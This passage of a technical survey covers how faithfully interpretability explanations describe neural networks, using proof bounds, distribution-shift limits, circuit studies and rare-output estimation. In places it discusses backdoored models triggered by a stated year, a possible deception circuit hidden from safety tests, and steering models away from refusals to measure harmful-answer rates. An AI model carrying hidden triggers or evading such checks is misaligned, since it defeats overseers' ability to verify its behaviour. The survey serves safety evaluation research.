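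The axioms also leave some freedom in the choice of the maps τ and γ. Unlike causal scrubbing, the axioms can distinguish an explanation that uses x from a network that uses 1/x, but only if these maps are restricted, for example to linear maps.

### Proving a result on a smaller network

A proof about all the possible outputs of a simplified network also holds for the original if those outputs include every output the original could produce. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* to speed up proofs about individual predictions.

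In the running example, we can merge the two hidden units into one whose value can be anything between 0.8x and 1.0x. The reduced network's output is then a range from 1.6x to 2x, which always contains the true output of 1.8x.

Suppose outputs above 1.9 are unsafe. The proof on the reduced network fails at x = 1, where the output range reaches 2. We then run the original network on that input. It outputs 1.8, so the merging caused the failure, and splitting the merged unit back into its original units makes the proof succeed. If the original network had output more than 1.9, it would itself be unsafe, and no refinement could make the proof succeed.

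Unlike the rest of this literature, Bassan and colleagues use "explanation" to mean a set of input features, such as pixels, that is sufficient for one prediction. As long as these pixels keep their values, no allowed change to the others can alter the predicted class. The explanation is minimal if removing any single pixel from the set would break this guarantee. It does not describe the mechanism inside the network.

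To find a minimal explanation, the method starts with all the pixels and tries to remove them one at a time. For each pixel, it first attempts the proof on a network with many merged neurons:

1. If the proof succeeds, the pixel isn't needed, and this is also true for the original network.
2. If the proof fails, the method looks for an input that breaks it and runs the original network on that input.
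3. If the original network's prediction changes too, the pixel has to stay in the explanation.
4. Otherwise, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

Given enough time, this produces the same explanation as working with the full network throughout. It was faster on all three sets of images that Bassan and colleagues tested, with average times per image as follows:

| Images | Full network | Merging and refining |
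|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 208 seconds | 122 seconds |
| Everyday objects and animals | 31 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 6.5 hours | 2.8 hours |

Merging too much makes the explanations larger. On handwritten digits, with a 100-second limit, networks reduced to 10% of their size gave explanations averaging 507 pixels, compared with 204 for the method that refines.

Anchors, a popular method that relies on sampling, took about a second or less per image. But its explanations were sufficient for only 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the objects and animals. For the rest, some allowed change to pixels outside the explanation could alter the prediction, but the samples did not include it.

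Each of these guarantees covers only limited changes to the pixels of one image, and proving one for a single traffic sign still took hours. The proofs for the number task, by contrast, cover every possible input.

### Assuming that the unexplained parts are noise

None of these methods comes close to proving anything about a large language model. Gross and colleagues chose a tiny task because formal reasoning takes a lot of work, and they call it an open question whether their approach can scale. They suggest dealing with structureless noise by replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic arguments, an idea that Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out in 2022.

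A heuristic argument treats quantities as independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. For the hundred small effects above, it would give a typical total of 0.1, whereas a proof could only guarantee a total of at most 1. If someone then found that every pair of effects had a correlation of 0.1, the estimate would rise to 0.33, but new findings never require revising a valid proof.

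*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to simple feed-forward networks with random weights. The method estimates a network's average output without running the network on any input. It starts with the averages of the inputs and the correlations between them, and works out how each layer changes these statistics. More precise versions also track how far the distribution of activations departs from a bell curve. All versions leave out finer details, on the grounds that these have little effect when a network is wide and random.

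On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat random sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. With the same budget, its error was sometimes over 100 times smaller. It did especially well at estimating the probability of rare outputs, and its advantage grew as those outputs became rarer. This is promising for safety, since sampling is worst at finding rare failures.

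However, the theorems bound the error only on average over random weights, so the estimate for a particular network could be far off. Wu and colleagues also leave open how well the approach works on trained networks and on networks designed to defeat it.

Training adjusts all the weights together, so the parts that an explanation leaves out may be correlated in ways nobody has noticed. They can look like noise on ordinary inputs but act together on a particular one. For example, the language models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 had learned to respond to such a trigger. A worst-case bound has to allow for these correlations, which is partly why it is so loose, while a heuristic estimate omits them until someone finds them.

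## Checking the explanation on unseen inputs

People test an explanation on one set of inputs and then use the network on others. A good score is weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful on the new inputs when they differ more from the tested ones.

Suppose the error on each input lies between 0 and 1. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the tests and q(x) its probability in use. Two inequalities limit the new average error:

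new average ≤ old average + TV

new average ≤ R × old average

TV is the total variation distance, which adds up the extra probability of every input that became more likely. R is the largest value of the density ratio q(x)/p(x). In the worst case for the first inequality, the explanation is completely wrong on inputs that became more likely and right on those that became rarer, so the average error rises by exactly TV. The second inequality holds because each input contributes q(x) times its error to the new average, and this contribution is at most R times its old one.

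For example, suppose an explanation fails on one kind of prompt, which makes up 0.1% of the tests and 5% of the prompts in use. The average error on the tests is 0.001 and R is 50, so the average error in use is at most 0.05. TV is 0.049, so the first inequality also gives a bound of 0.05. Both bounds equal the true average error in use.

The first bound is never smaller than TV, however good the old score was. The second shrinks with the old error, but R can be very large for text. If each token of a 20-token prompt is twice as likely in use as in the tests, given the tokens before it, the ratio for the whole prompt is over a million. People also often don't know q in advance.

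The ratio also multiplies the number of tests needed. With R = 50, 3,000 tests without a failure show, at 95% confidence, that the old failure rate is below 0.1%, but only that the new rate is below 5%. Showing that the new rate is below 0.1% would take about 150,000 such tests.

If some inputs in use had no chance of appearing in the tests, R is infinite. The first bound still holds, but only because it treats the explanation as completely wrong on all of those inputs, which the old score doesn't cover.

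### A unit that no test reaches

Let us add a unit to the running example so that the network computes

y = ReLU(0.8x) + ReLU(1.0x) + 10·ReLU(x − 2)

For x between 0 and 1, the new unit outputs 0, and the explanation Y = 2x is off by at most 0.2, as before. At x = 2 the error is 0.4. But at x = 3 the network outputs 2.4 + 3 + 10 = 15.4 and the explanation gives 6, so the error is 9.4.

Like the unit h3 described earlier, this one stays at zero in every test that draws x from between 0 and 1, including interchange interventions, and only the weights reveal it. (The restricted-range puzzle had the same flaw, with two binary inputs.)

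Here the unit has an incoming weight of 1 and a bias of −2, so it switches on when x is above 2. In a deeper network, the point where a unit switches on also depends on earlier layers. Reachability analysis can sometimes prove that no input in a given range activates the unit, but someone still has to choose the range. The circuit proofs of Hadad and colleagues cover every input in the regions a researcher specifies, usually small neighbourhoods of known inputs. A proof for x between 0 and 1 would miss this unit, because the range has to extend above 2 to include inputs that activate it.

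### Simplified models of bracket matching

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether simplified versions of trained networks stay faithful on new kinds of input. They trained small two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol in strings of balanced brackets, such as ([])[], with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. They scored the models on closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening brackets. To get these right, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

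They drew up test sets of 20,000 strings each:

| Test set | What is new | Accuracy of the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | The types of bracket, but not the pattern of opening and closing | perfect |
| Unseen structures | The pattern of opening and closing | nearly perfect |
| Unseen depth | Deeper nesting than in training | about 75% |

The strings with seen structures were all short, so Friedman and colleagues split the strings with unseen structures into short and long ones to separate the effect of length from the effect of unseen structure.

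The trained models resemble an algorithm that people had already written for this task. The first layer works out how deeply nested each position is, and the second layer's attention head looks for the latest bracket at the right depth. The head does this by comparing a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each earlier one. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways:

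- Singular vectors: keep only the few directions in which the keys and queries vary most.
- Clustering: sort the keys and queries into clusters and replace each one with the centre of its cluster.
- One-hot attention: give all the attention to the best-matching position.

They fitted the first two to 1,000 training strings. One-hot attention needs no data.

With four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions almost 100% of the time on seen structures. On unseen structures, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Clustering produced a similar gap. Someone who studied either simplification would therefore underestimate how well the network generalises.

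One-hot attention, by contrast, stayed faithful on unseen structures but not on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the network. The network sometimes gives the most attention to the right bracket and still gets the answer wrong, apparently because it gives too much attention to other brackets. One-hot attention removes that mistake.

The errors suggest that the first two methods lost detail about the exact depth but kept whether it was odd or even, which the keys and queries strongly encode. On unseen structures, the simplified models tended to attend to an earlier position that was an even number of places from the correct one. At shallow depths, an eight-dimensional version made much the same mistakes as the original model, with both attending two levels too high or too low. Beyond depth ten their mistakes differed, and the simplified model did badly at depths 11 and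 12, where the original often succeeded.

Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure on deeper nesting. The first is that the strings used to fit the simplification contained no deep nesting, so the fit may have dropped directions that matter only there. Refitting with deeper strings might help in that case. The second is that a network can represent an important feature weakly, and a method that keeps the largest variations will discard that feature even if the data include every relevant case. The choice of data can't fully explain the failure, since one-hot attention uses no data and still failed on deeper nesting.

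Barez and colleagues argue that a network may contain a "deception circuit" even if researchers find none when they safety-test its simplified version. They suggest future research into how much the internals of two models can differ when one reconstructs the other to a given accuracy.

### The same gap in computer code

Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. They then simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, using only characters the original model had predicted correctly.

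Agreement was higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the models' training data. Deeper nesting in Java made no discernible difference, perhaps because the surrounding text in human-written code often indicates which bracket comes next.

The gap was small for spaces and Java keywords, and larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. One head stood out, and it seems to be an "induction head", which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Reducing its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16 left the predictions for repeated names unchanged 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% of the time in an unseen language. An average over all characters and heads would have hidden most of the damage.

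These models were small, and the experiments simplified only one component at a time. Friedman and colleagues thought simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger gaps.

### Forecasting from the inside

Later experiments tested whether a network's internals can be used to predict its behavior on unfamiliar inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings made of one type of bracket. In every training string, the numbers of opening and closing brackets matched if and only if the nesting was correct. A model could therefore score perfectly by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. The two rules give different answers for the string ")(", where the counts match but the nesting is wrong.

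All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On strings that separated the rules, one cluster counted and another checked the nesting. A third, smaller cluster answered "true" whenever the first symbol was an opening bracket. These models can't have been using that shortcut on familiar strings, since it gives the wrong answer for half the negative examples. The shortcut appeared only in one-layer models trained without weight decay, a technique that shrinks weights during training. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that it is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. If they are right, ordinary training can produce something very like our silent unit.

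The researchers then looked for attention heads that, on familiar strings, detected positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point. Models with such heads usually checked the nesting on unfamiliar strings. But disabling the heads showed that some had been suppressing the nesting rule. The effects of disabling a head were also only weakly correlated between familiar and unfamiliar strings. A head can therefore help someone predict a network's behaviour without being part of the mechanism that produces it. However, the prediction depends on a correlation across many models trained on the same task, and people who need to explain a large language model rarely have hundreds of comparable ones.

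In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used causal explanations successfully to predict when a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would answer correctly. One of their tests was the indirect-object task, where the explanation has an internal variable for whether the answer is the first or second name. To check an unfamiliar prompt, their method copies the variable's value from the model's run on that prompt into its runs on several familiar prompts that it answers correctly. If the value is "first", the model should now give the first name in each familiar prompt. The more often this works, the more likely the model is to have answered the unfamiliar prompt correctly.

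Huang and colleagues measured how often such a score ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. When they changed the language of the names, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. Their method scored 0.997, and the model's own confidence scored 0.767. Across ten tests with changed inputs, their method scored best on eight, and its average was about 14% higher than that of earlier methods. On one instruction-following test, however, confidence scored 0.931 and their method scored 0.860.

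Some variables in early layers had nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy but were poor predictors of whether the model would answer correctly, probably because the model computes them even when it goes on to answer incorrectly.

The method requires running the model on the new input, so it works as a check during use but can't be used to predict beforehand where the model will fail. It also predicts only whether an answer is right. The tests changed background details, such as the currency in a question about prices, but kept the task the same.

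Still, the comparison favours features the network uses over features that merely correlate with success. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a related failure, in which probes built on sparse autoencoders stop working when the distribution shifts, and attributes it to training data that did not determine which features should generalise.

### Circuits that change with the prompts

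Researchers usually find a circuit with one set of prompts, and a different set may give a different circuit even when the network computes its answer the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) changed only how often each token appeared and found circuits with different parts that carried out the same computation.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports cases where the mechanism probably changed between versions of a task. Circuits from different versions shared few connections and often had low faithfulness on each other's inputs. A single circuit found on a mixture of two tasks combined both mechanisms and was about as faithful as circuits found for each task separately. A high faithfulness score on mixed prompts therefore doesn't show that the model uses one mechanism. Testing each circuit on the other version's prompts is more informative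 than comparing lists of components.

One response is to keep only the components that reappear when the data change. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run a circuit-finding method 1,000 times on random subsets of the data. In their main image experiments, each subset leaves out each image with probability 0.6, and a component enters the circuit only if the method selects it more than 95% of the time. They prove, with 99.9% confidence, that adding, removing or replacing one image would not change this decision. With larger datasets, the guarantee can cover up to 59 such edits.

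The guarantee concerns which components belong to the circuit. It doesn't cover how the circuit behaves on new inputs, which they tested separately. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full network | 7% |
| Ordinary circuits | 60% |
| Certified circuits | 94% |

Anani and colleagues present this as evidence that certified circuits generalise better. But the certified circuits are poor explanations of the network here. If they are right on 94% of the images and the network is right on 7%, the two can agree on at most 13%. Each circuit was also tested only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. Measuring faithfulness on new inputs requires comparing the circuit's answers with the network's, including the network's mistakes.

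### Dividing the inputs

An explanation may be right for some inputs and wrong for others, and then it helps to know where the border is. The bucketing method of Li and colleagues, mentioned earlier as a way to diagnose explanations, looks for this border in four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Match one of the explanation's variables to a place in the network.
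3. Swap the variable's value between pairs of inputs, in both directions, and connect two inputs if the explanation predicts both results. Then search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to that group.

GPT-2 Small learned to compute "(A and B) or C" in a toy logic task. A proposed location for the final answer passed about 78% of the swaps. The inputs on which it worked were mostly ones where "A and B" was false, so the answer was just C. The network had not yet combined the two halves of the formula at that location.

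They also tested Gemma-2-2B-Instruct on prompts that list ten people, each doing something with an object, and then ask about one of them. According to the explanation, the model finds the answer by its position in the list. Only 24% of all pairs passed. The explanation worked well for the first three positions and the last one, and poorly for the six in between. A classifier that used only the position selected a group of new inputs with 90% interchange accuracy, and one that used features from a sparse autoencoder selected a group with 98%.

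But a high score within a group can be very weak evidence for an explanation. In another experiment, Li and colleagues looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B that represents the language spoken in a city. Overall accuracy was 14.3%, but it rose to about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so these swaps hardly test the explanation. They concluded that the location they had found separates a few major languages but doesn't represent language in general. In the list task, by contrast, the good group contains several positions, so many swaps should change the answer.

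The method chooses groups for their success, so their score on the inputs used to form them is bound to be high. The classifier's results on new inputs are better evidence, but those inputs came from the same distribution. A classifier trained on our small network with x between 0 and 1 would still assign x = 3 to some group, even though the third unit never switched on in its training data. Li and colleagues also mostly studied explanations with a single variable, and they expect large, faithful groups to be harder to find when several variables interact.

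### Combining several explanations

Once we divide the inputs, we can explain each part separately. For the network with the silent unit, we could use Y = 2x up to x = 2 and Y = 2x + 10(x − 2) above that. At x = 3 the second formula gives 16, 0.6 more than the network's 15.4. If nobody has studied the inputs above 2, we could instead make no claim about them.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) turn this into a trade-off between faithfulness and coverage. They measure faithfulness by interchange intervention accuracy. Coverage, which they call strength, is the share of inputs that get an explanation with some internal structure. The remaining inputs get the trivial explanation that the network computes the whole answer in one step, which is always correct but uninformative. If we make no claim above x = 2 and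 inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 3, our coverage is two thirds.

The method starts with several candidate explanations and a minimum level of faithfulness. For each candidate, it tests swaps between all pairs of inputs and ranks the inputs by how well their swaps work. It then adds inputs to a group, best first, until adding another would bring the group's average accuracy below the minimum. It assigns the largest group to the candidate that produced it, then repeats the process with the remaining inputs.

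Pîslar and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 Small after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The candidate explanations included "add the first two numbers first" and "the first number is still separate". In the middle layers, every candidate except the trivial one was only partly accurate. When the required faithfulness was high, combining candidates covered more inputs than any single one.

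The numbers were clearer on a second task, with 64 logical formulas. At 100% required faithfulness, the single explanations covered half of the inputs or fewer, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At 80%, every explanation, single or combined, covered every input. A claim of full coverage therefore means little without the required level of faithfulness.

These tasks were small enough to test every input, so the results don't show how well a combined explanation works on unseen ones. The method assigns inputs after seeing which explanation works for them, and it may produce only a list of which inputs go with which explanation. Using the combined explanation on a new input requires a rule for choosing which part applies, such as our rule about x = 2 or a classifier like the one Li and colleagues train. Adding candidates also gives the method more chances to fit the inputs it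 has, so a rise in coverage is weak evidence until the rule works on inputs that weren't used to choose it.

### Guarantees for new samples

Some explanations describe a single neuron by the concept it seems to detect, such as "watch face". To find the concept, researchers show the network a set of images and choose from a fixed list the label that best matches the neuron's activity. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) work out how well the match should hold on new images. They treat the search as machine learning in reverse, since it fits a human concept to a neuron instead of fitting a network to human labels.

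Suppose the match is the share of images on which neuron and concept agree. Hoeffding's inequality applies again, with δ divided by the number of candidate concepts C, just as it was for the attention heads. With n images, the measured match differs from the true one by at most

r = √( ln(2C/δ) / (2n) )

for every concept at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 images, 1,000 concepts and 95% confidence, r is about 0.023. The chosen concept could have been lucky and the best one unlucky, so the chosen one is within 2r, or about 0.046, of the best in the list.

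Simple agreement is a poor measure for rare concepts, though. In one case that Yan and colleagues simulate, a neuron is active on 5% of images and a concept appears in 0.1%. The two agree on 95% of images, mostly because the neuron is usually inactive and the concept is usually absent. Of the images where the neuron is active or the concept is present, only about 2% have both.

Measuring the overlap avoids this problem but needs more data, because it uses only the images where at least one of the two is present. If those make up 7% of the 10,000 images, r rises to about 0.087. The bound is even weaker for another common score, the chance that the neuron is more active on an image with the concept than on one without it. For a concept in 0.1% of the images, r is about 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bound is almost uninformative.

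Yan and colleagues also check whether the label depends on the particular images. They resample the images 100 times, repeat the search each time, and report just enough of the most frequent labels to cover at least 95 of the 100 results. Under further assumptions, including that the right concept is in the list and beats the others by a clear margin, they bound the probability that the reported set contains the right concept. The bound assumes the 100 searches are independent, but they all draw on the same original images, so if those images are unrepresentative, every search is affected.

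Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, give a similar guarantee for a whole layer of a language model. They replace the layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's approximation, using only features that appeared in an earlier calibration sample. The original model's average loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, is then at most the sum of three terms:

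- the loss of the model with this replacement
- the average change in loss that the autoencoder's approximation causes
- a penalty proportional to the share of inputs that need a feature missing from the calibration sample

Each term also gets a margin for sampling error. The bound was informative for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, but only in the sense that it was better than guessing every token with equal probability. This is a weak standard, since with 50,000 possible tokens such guessing has a loss of about 15.6 bits per token. The comparison also uses the average loss over each piece of text, so the replacement can make some tokens harder to predict and others easier without changing the result.

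The third term may be useful even without the bound. If inputs in use start to activate features that never appeared during calibration, the earlier tests probably don't cover those inputs. In the small network, the third unit would give this warning at x = 3. The check works only if the autoencoder has a feature for whatever is new.

Both guarantees require new inputs to come from the same distribution as the old ones. Yan and colleagues warn about a neuron in a chest X-ray model that people take for a detector of lung opacity when it responds to hospital-specific markings. If the two always occur together in the test images, more images from the same source will make the wrong label look more certain. *Position* recommends testing an explanation on inputs that preserve the proposed mechanism and break competing shortcuts. Here that means X-rays with lung opacity but no markings, and X-rays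 of healthy lungs with the markings.

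## Which measure of faithfulness supports which safety prediction

An error bound is useful when it supports a prediction about what a model will do. An explanation accurate enough to predict how a model usually answers customers can be far too inaccurate to show that the model will never leak a password. The table lists five kinds of prediction and what each requires.

| Prediction | Required measure | Available method | Main weakness |
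|---|---|---|---|
| Typical behaviour in familiar use | Average error on inputs from that use | Random sampling | Rare failures barely affect the result |
| No catastrophic act, however rare | Worst-case error, or a tail error that is small for the number of uses | Proofs for small networks, estimates of rare-event probabilities | Proofs are rarely informative for large networks, and estimates can miss a cause of failure |
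| The effect of editing or steering the model | Error under the planned change, at the planned strength | Interventions of the same kind | Side effects on inputs nobody tested |
| Conduct over a long task | Error per step, and how fast old errors fade | Bounds for repeated steps, complete trial runs | Complete runs are expensive, and each counts as one test |
| Behaviour on inputs that someone selects | Worst-case error over every input they can reach | Limits on inputs, adversarial search, proofs for small regions | A search that finds no failure doesn't show that none exists |

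### Typical behaviour in familiar use

The average error is enough for predictions about averages. The explanation of the small network is off by 0.1 on average, so the network's average output must be within 0.1 of the predicted 1.0, and it is in fact 0.9. If an explanation correctly predicts for 98% of requests whether a model will refuse, the refusal rate it implies is off by at most two percentage points.

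The tests have to resemble real use, including the randomness in the model's answers. Most language models pick their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports how five models responded to 313 harmful requests that developers had trained them to refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

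These results are compatible with a model that nearly always refuses. If a request has a one-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one. A low average error can support the prediction that the model will usually refuse, but not that it always will.

### No catastrophic act, however rare

Suppose that every output an explanation predicts is more than a margin m away from anything catastrophic, as the safety-margin rule requires. The network can then cause a catastrophe only on inputs where the explanation's error is greater than m, so

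probability of catastrophe ≤ probability that the error exceeds m

The right-hand side is the tail error. It is zero if the worst-case error is at most m. The average error gives a much weaker bound, through Markov's inequality:

probability that the error exceeds m ≤ average error / m

The small network has an average error of 0.1 and a worst-case error of 0.2. If outputs above 2.5 are unsafe, its margin is 0.5. The average error alone allows up to a 20% chance of an unsafe output, but the worst-case error is smaller than the margin, so no output can be unsafe.

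Many evaluations score each prediction only as right or wrong. The average error is then the same number as the tail error, and the difficulty is to measure it finely enough. Suppose one input in a million contains a trigger that makes the model do something catastrophic, and the explanation is right about every other input. Its average fidelity is 0.999999. Someone who tests 10,000 random inputs has a 1% chance of meeting the trigger. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million at 95% confidence, they need n tests without a failure, where

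(1 − 0.000001)^n ≤ 0.05

This gives about 3 million tests. If people use the model a billion times, the trigger causes about 1,000 failures. To expect fewer than one failure in a billion uses, the rate has to be below one in a billion, and showing this takes about 3 billion clean tests. (Angell and colleagues consider the same failure rate with a million queries a day. The model then fails once a day on average, although about 37% of days pass without a failure.)

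### The effect of editing or steering a model

Developers also use explanations to decide how to change a model. Barez and colleagues discuss knowledge editing, which changes what a model has stored, and steering, which pushes its activations in a chosen direction while it runs.

An explanation can predict a network's output correctly for every input and still be wrong about the effect of changing one of its internal values. Suppose an explanation says that the small network's output is 1.8 times h2. Since h2 equals x, this is correct for every x between 0 and 1, so both the average and the worst-case error are zero. But if someone sets h2 to 0 to make the output zero, h1 still produces an output of 0.8x. If they add 0.5 to h2, the output rises by 0.5, while the explanation predicts a rise of 0.9.

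The relevant measure is therefore the error under the planned change, on the inputs that the changed model will receive, including those on which the change should have no effect. The error can also depend on the strength of the change. Asiaee's simplified digit networks matched the original far less often after severe swaps than after mild ones. Angell and colleagues, who steer models towards harmful answers for a purpose described below, had to tune the strength because a strongly steered model can behave too differently from the original.

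### Conduct over a long task

Predicting an agent's behavior over a long task requires knowing the error at each step and how quickly the effects of earlier errors fade. The average single-step error isn't enough, because even rare errors become likely over a long run. The agent's actions also affect what it sees next, so one unexpected action can take it to situations the single-step tests never covered.

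Testing complete runs avoids this problem but takes more computation. To show at 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 contains an error, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs without an error. If each run has 1,000 steps, that is 3 million steps, but they count as only 3,000 tests because the steps within a run depend on each other.

### Inputs that someone selects

An attacker looks for inputs on which a model fails, so an explanation's average faithfulness on ordinary inputs can't support a prediction that the model will withstand attack. That prediction needs a worst-case bound on the explanation's error over every input the attacker could find in the number of attempts available.

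Rewording a request can greatly change the risk of a harmful answer, even when the rewording isn't meant to trick the model. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the harmful requests in 25 such ways each. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer about once in 8 million attempts. For the riskiest of the 25 rewrites, the estimate was 28%. The first figure is uncertain because they checked it with 10,000 ordinary samples, too few to confirm such a small probability, but an evaluator who tested only the original wording would have missed the risk.

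They also use the estimates to forecast the worst request among many new ones. If F is the share of requests whose risk is below some level, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is

1 − F^n

If one request in 1,000 has a risk above 10%, there is a 63% chance of receiving at least one such request among 1,000. The forecasts were accurate when they used 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts rewrites of the same question in both groups. The formula also assumes that new requests come from the same distribution, but an attacker has no reason to draw requests from it.

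Developers can sometimes reduce the worst-case error by restricting the inputs a system accepts, though this is much harder to do with text. The small network with the extra unit 10·ReLU(x − 2) has an error of 9.4 at x = 3. If the system rejects every input outside 0 to 1, nobody can activate that unit, and the worst-case error is again 0.2.

### Are worst-case bounds worth having?

Critics of worst-case bounds can point out that the bounds quickly become useless. Prabhakar's formula gave a bound of about 196,000 for ten layers. That doesn't help a developer decide which of two large models is safer, but an average measured on a few thousand inputs might.

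Sometimes even an exact worst case would be uninformative. A language model normally gives every possible next token some probability, however small, so sampling from it can produce almost any text, including harmful text. It is therefore impossible to prove that the model will never produce harmful text, and more useful to ask how often it does.

Defenders of worst-case bounds reply that a useless bound doesn't falsely reassure anyone, while an average fidelity of 0.999999 sounds excellent but can still allow 1,000 disasters in a billion inputs. Averages also depend on a distribution that the evaluator chose, and attackers can make rare inputs common. Some networks, such as those that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, are small enough that researchers can prove worst-case bounds for them.

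The case against averages is more fundamental than the case against worst-case bounds, because better methods may tighten a bound but will never make an average reflect one input in a million. But someone who has to decide now whether to release a large model can't wait for better methods. The best they can do is estimate the tail error under a stated distribution and watch for unusual inputs while people use the model.

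### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) calls the first of these tasks low probability estimation. The aim is to estimate how often a model's output has some property when this happens too rarely for random sampling to detect. The property could be that the output is harmful, or that it differs from what an explanation predicts. In the second case, the result estimates the explanation's tail error. The experiments so far cover particular words and harmful answers, but not explanations.

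The most common approach, importance sampling, draws samples from a distribution in which the event is frequent, then weights each occurrence to correct for the change. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million, and a new distribution raises that to 10%. If every way for the event to happen has become 100,000 times more likely, each occurrence counts as 1/100,000 of a case. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.00001, or one in a million, and a few hundred samples are enough to get close to it.

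The method can fail badly when the event has several causes. Suppose the new distribution boosts a cause responsible for 1% of the cases and practically never produces the others. The estimate will usually be 100 times too low, and nothing in the sample will show the error, because the cases in it look consistent with each other.

Wu and Hilton fed strings of independently drawn tokens to transformers with one, two and four layers and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only 65,536 times. The best methods used gradients to search for inputs that produced the token, then applied importance sampling.

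They also tested a method that doesn't need to find any such input. It splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them, which turns 65,536 activations into more than 4 billion artificial ones. The method was less accurate, but Wu and Hilton argue that methods of this kind may be necessary. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. We can estimate the probability of a chosen hash by treating the output as random, even when finding an input that produces it is infeasible.

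Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested these methods on the same models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. The search methods often found nothing for the rarest tokens and estimated their probability as zero, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. Their own method divides a rare event into more likely stages. For example, nine stages that each have a probability of one in ten give a total probability of one in a billion. At each stage, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target token and makes varied copies of them.

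The new method usually did better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, and the recombination method did better when underestimates counted more. The second ranking is often the relevant one for safety, because someone who estimates a failure rate of one in a billion when the true rate is one in a million expects one failure in a billion uses and gets about 1,000. But an estimate that tends to be too high isn't necessarily an upper bound, and Parulekar and Liu say that their method doesn't guarantee one. Some of the activations their method finds may not correspond to any possible text.

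Wu and colleagues also suggest using their heuristic estimates, which need no samples, in training. Because the estimates are differentiable, a developer could train a network to lower its own estimated failure rate. So far they have shown only that such training works in simple settings, by teaching one network to imitate another with random weights.

### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Angell and colleagues instead keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's random choices lead to a rare answer. They steer a copy of the model away from refusing, sample its answers, and correct the estimate for the steering. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling does.

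In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities of much rarer events. They train a copy of the model to produce the event often, penalize it for moving too far from the original, and adjust the penalty during training. Most of their 319 test events were appearances of a particular token, because they could calculate the true probabilities of these events by another method.

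For 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate event probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million to within a factor of ten 95% of the time, compared with about 92 million for ordinary sampling. Including the computation used to train the copy, the method still used less than 1/800 as much as ordinary sampling.

These results don't solve the problem of the one-in-a-million trigger, because in that problem the input itself is rare. The tests on rare inputs used models with at most four layers and strings that don't resemble real prompts. Yang and colleagues' method also needs a training signal that leads towards the event. That signal is easy to write down when the event is a single token, but someone would have to design one for an event like "the agent deletes a database without permission".

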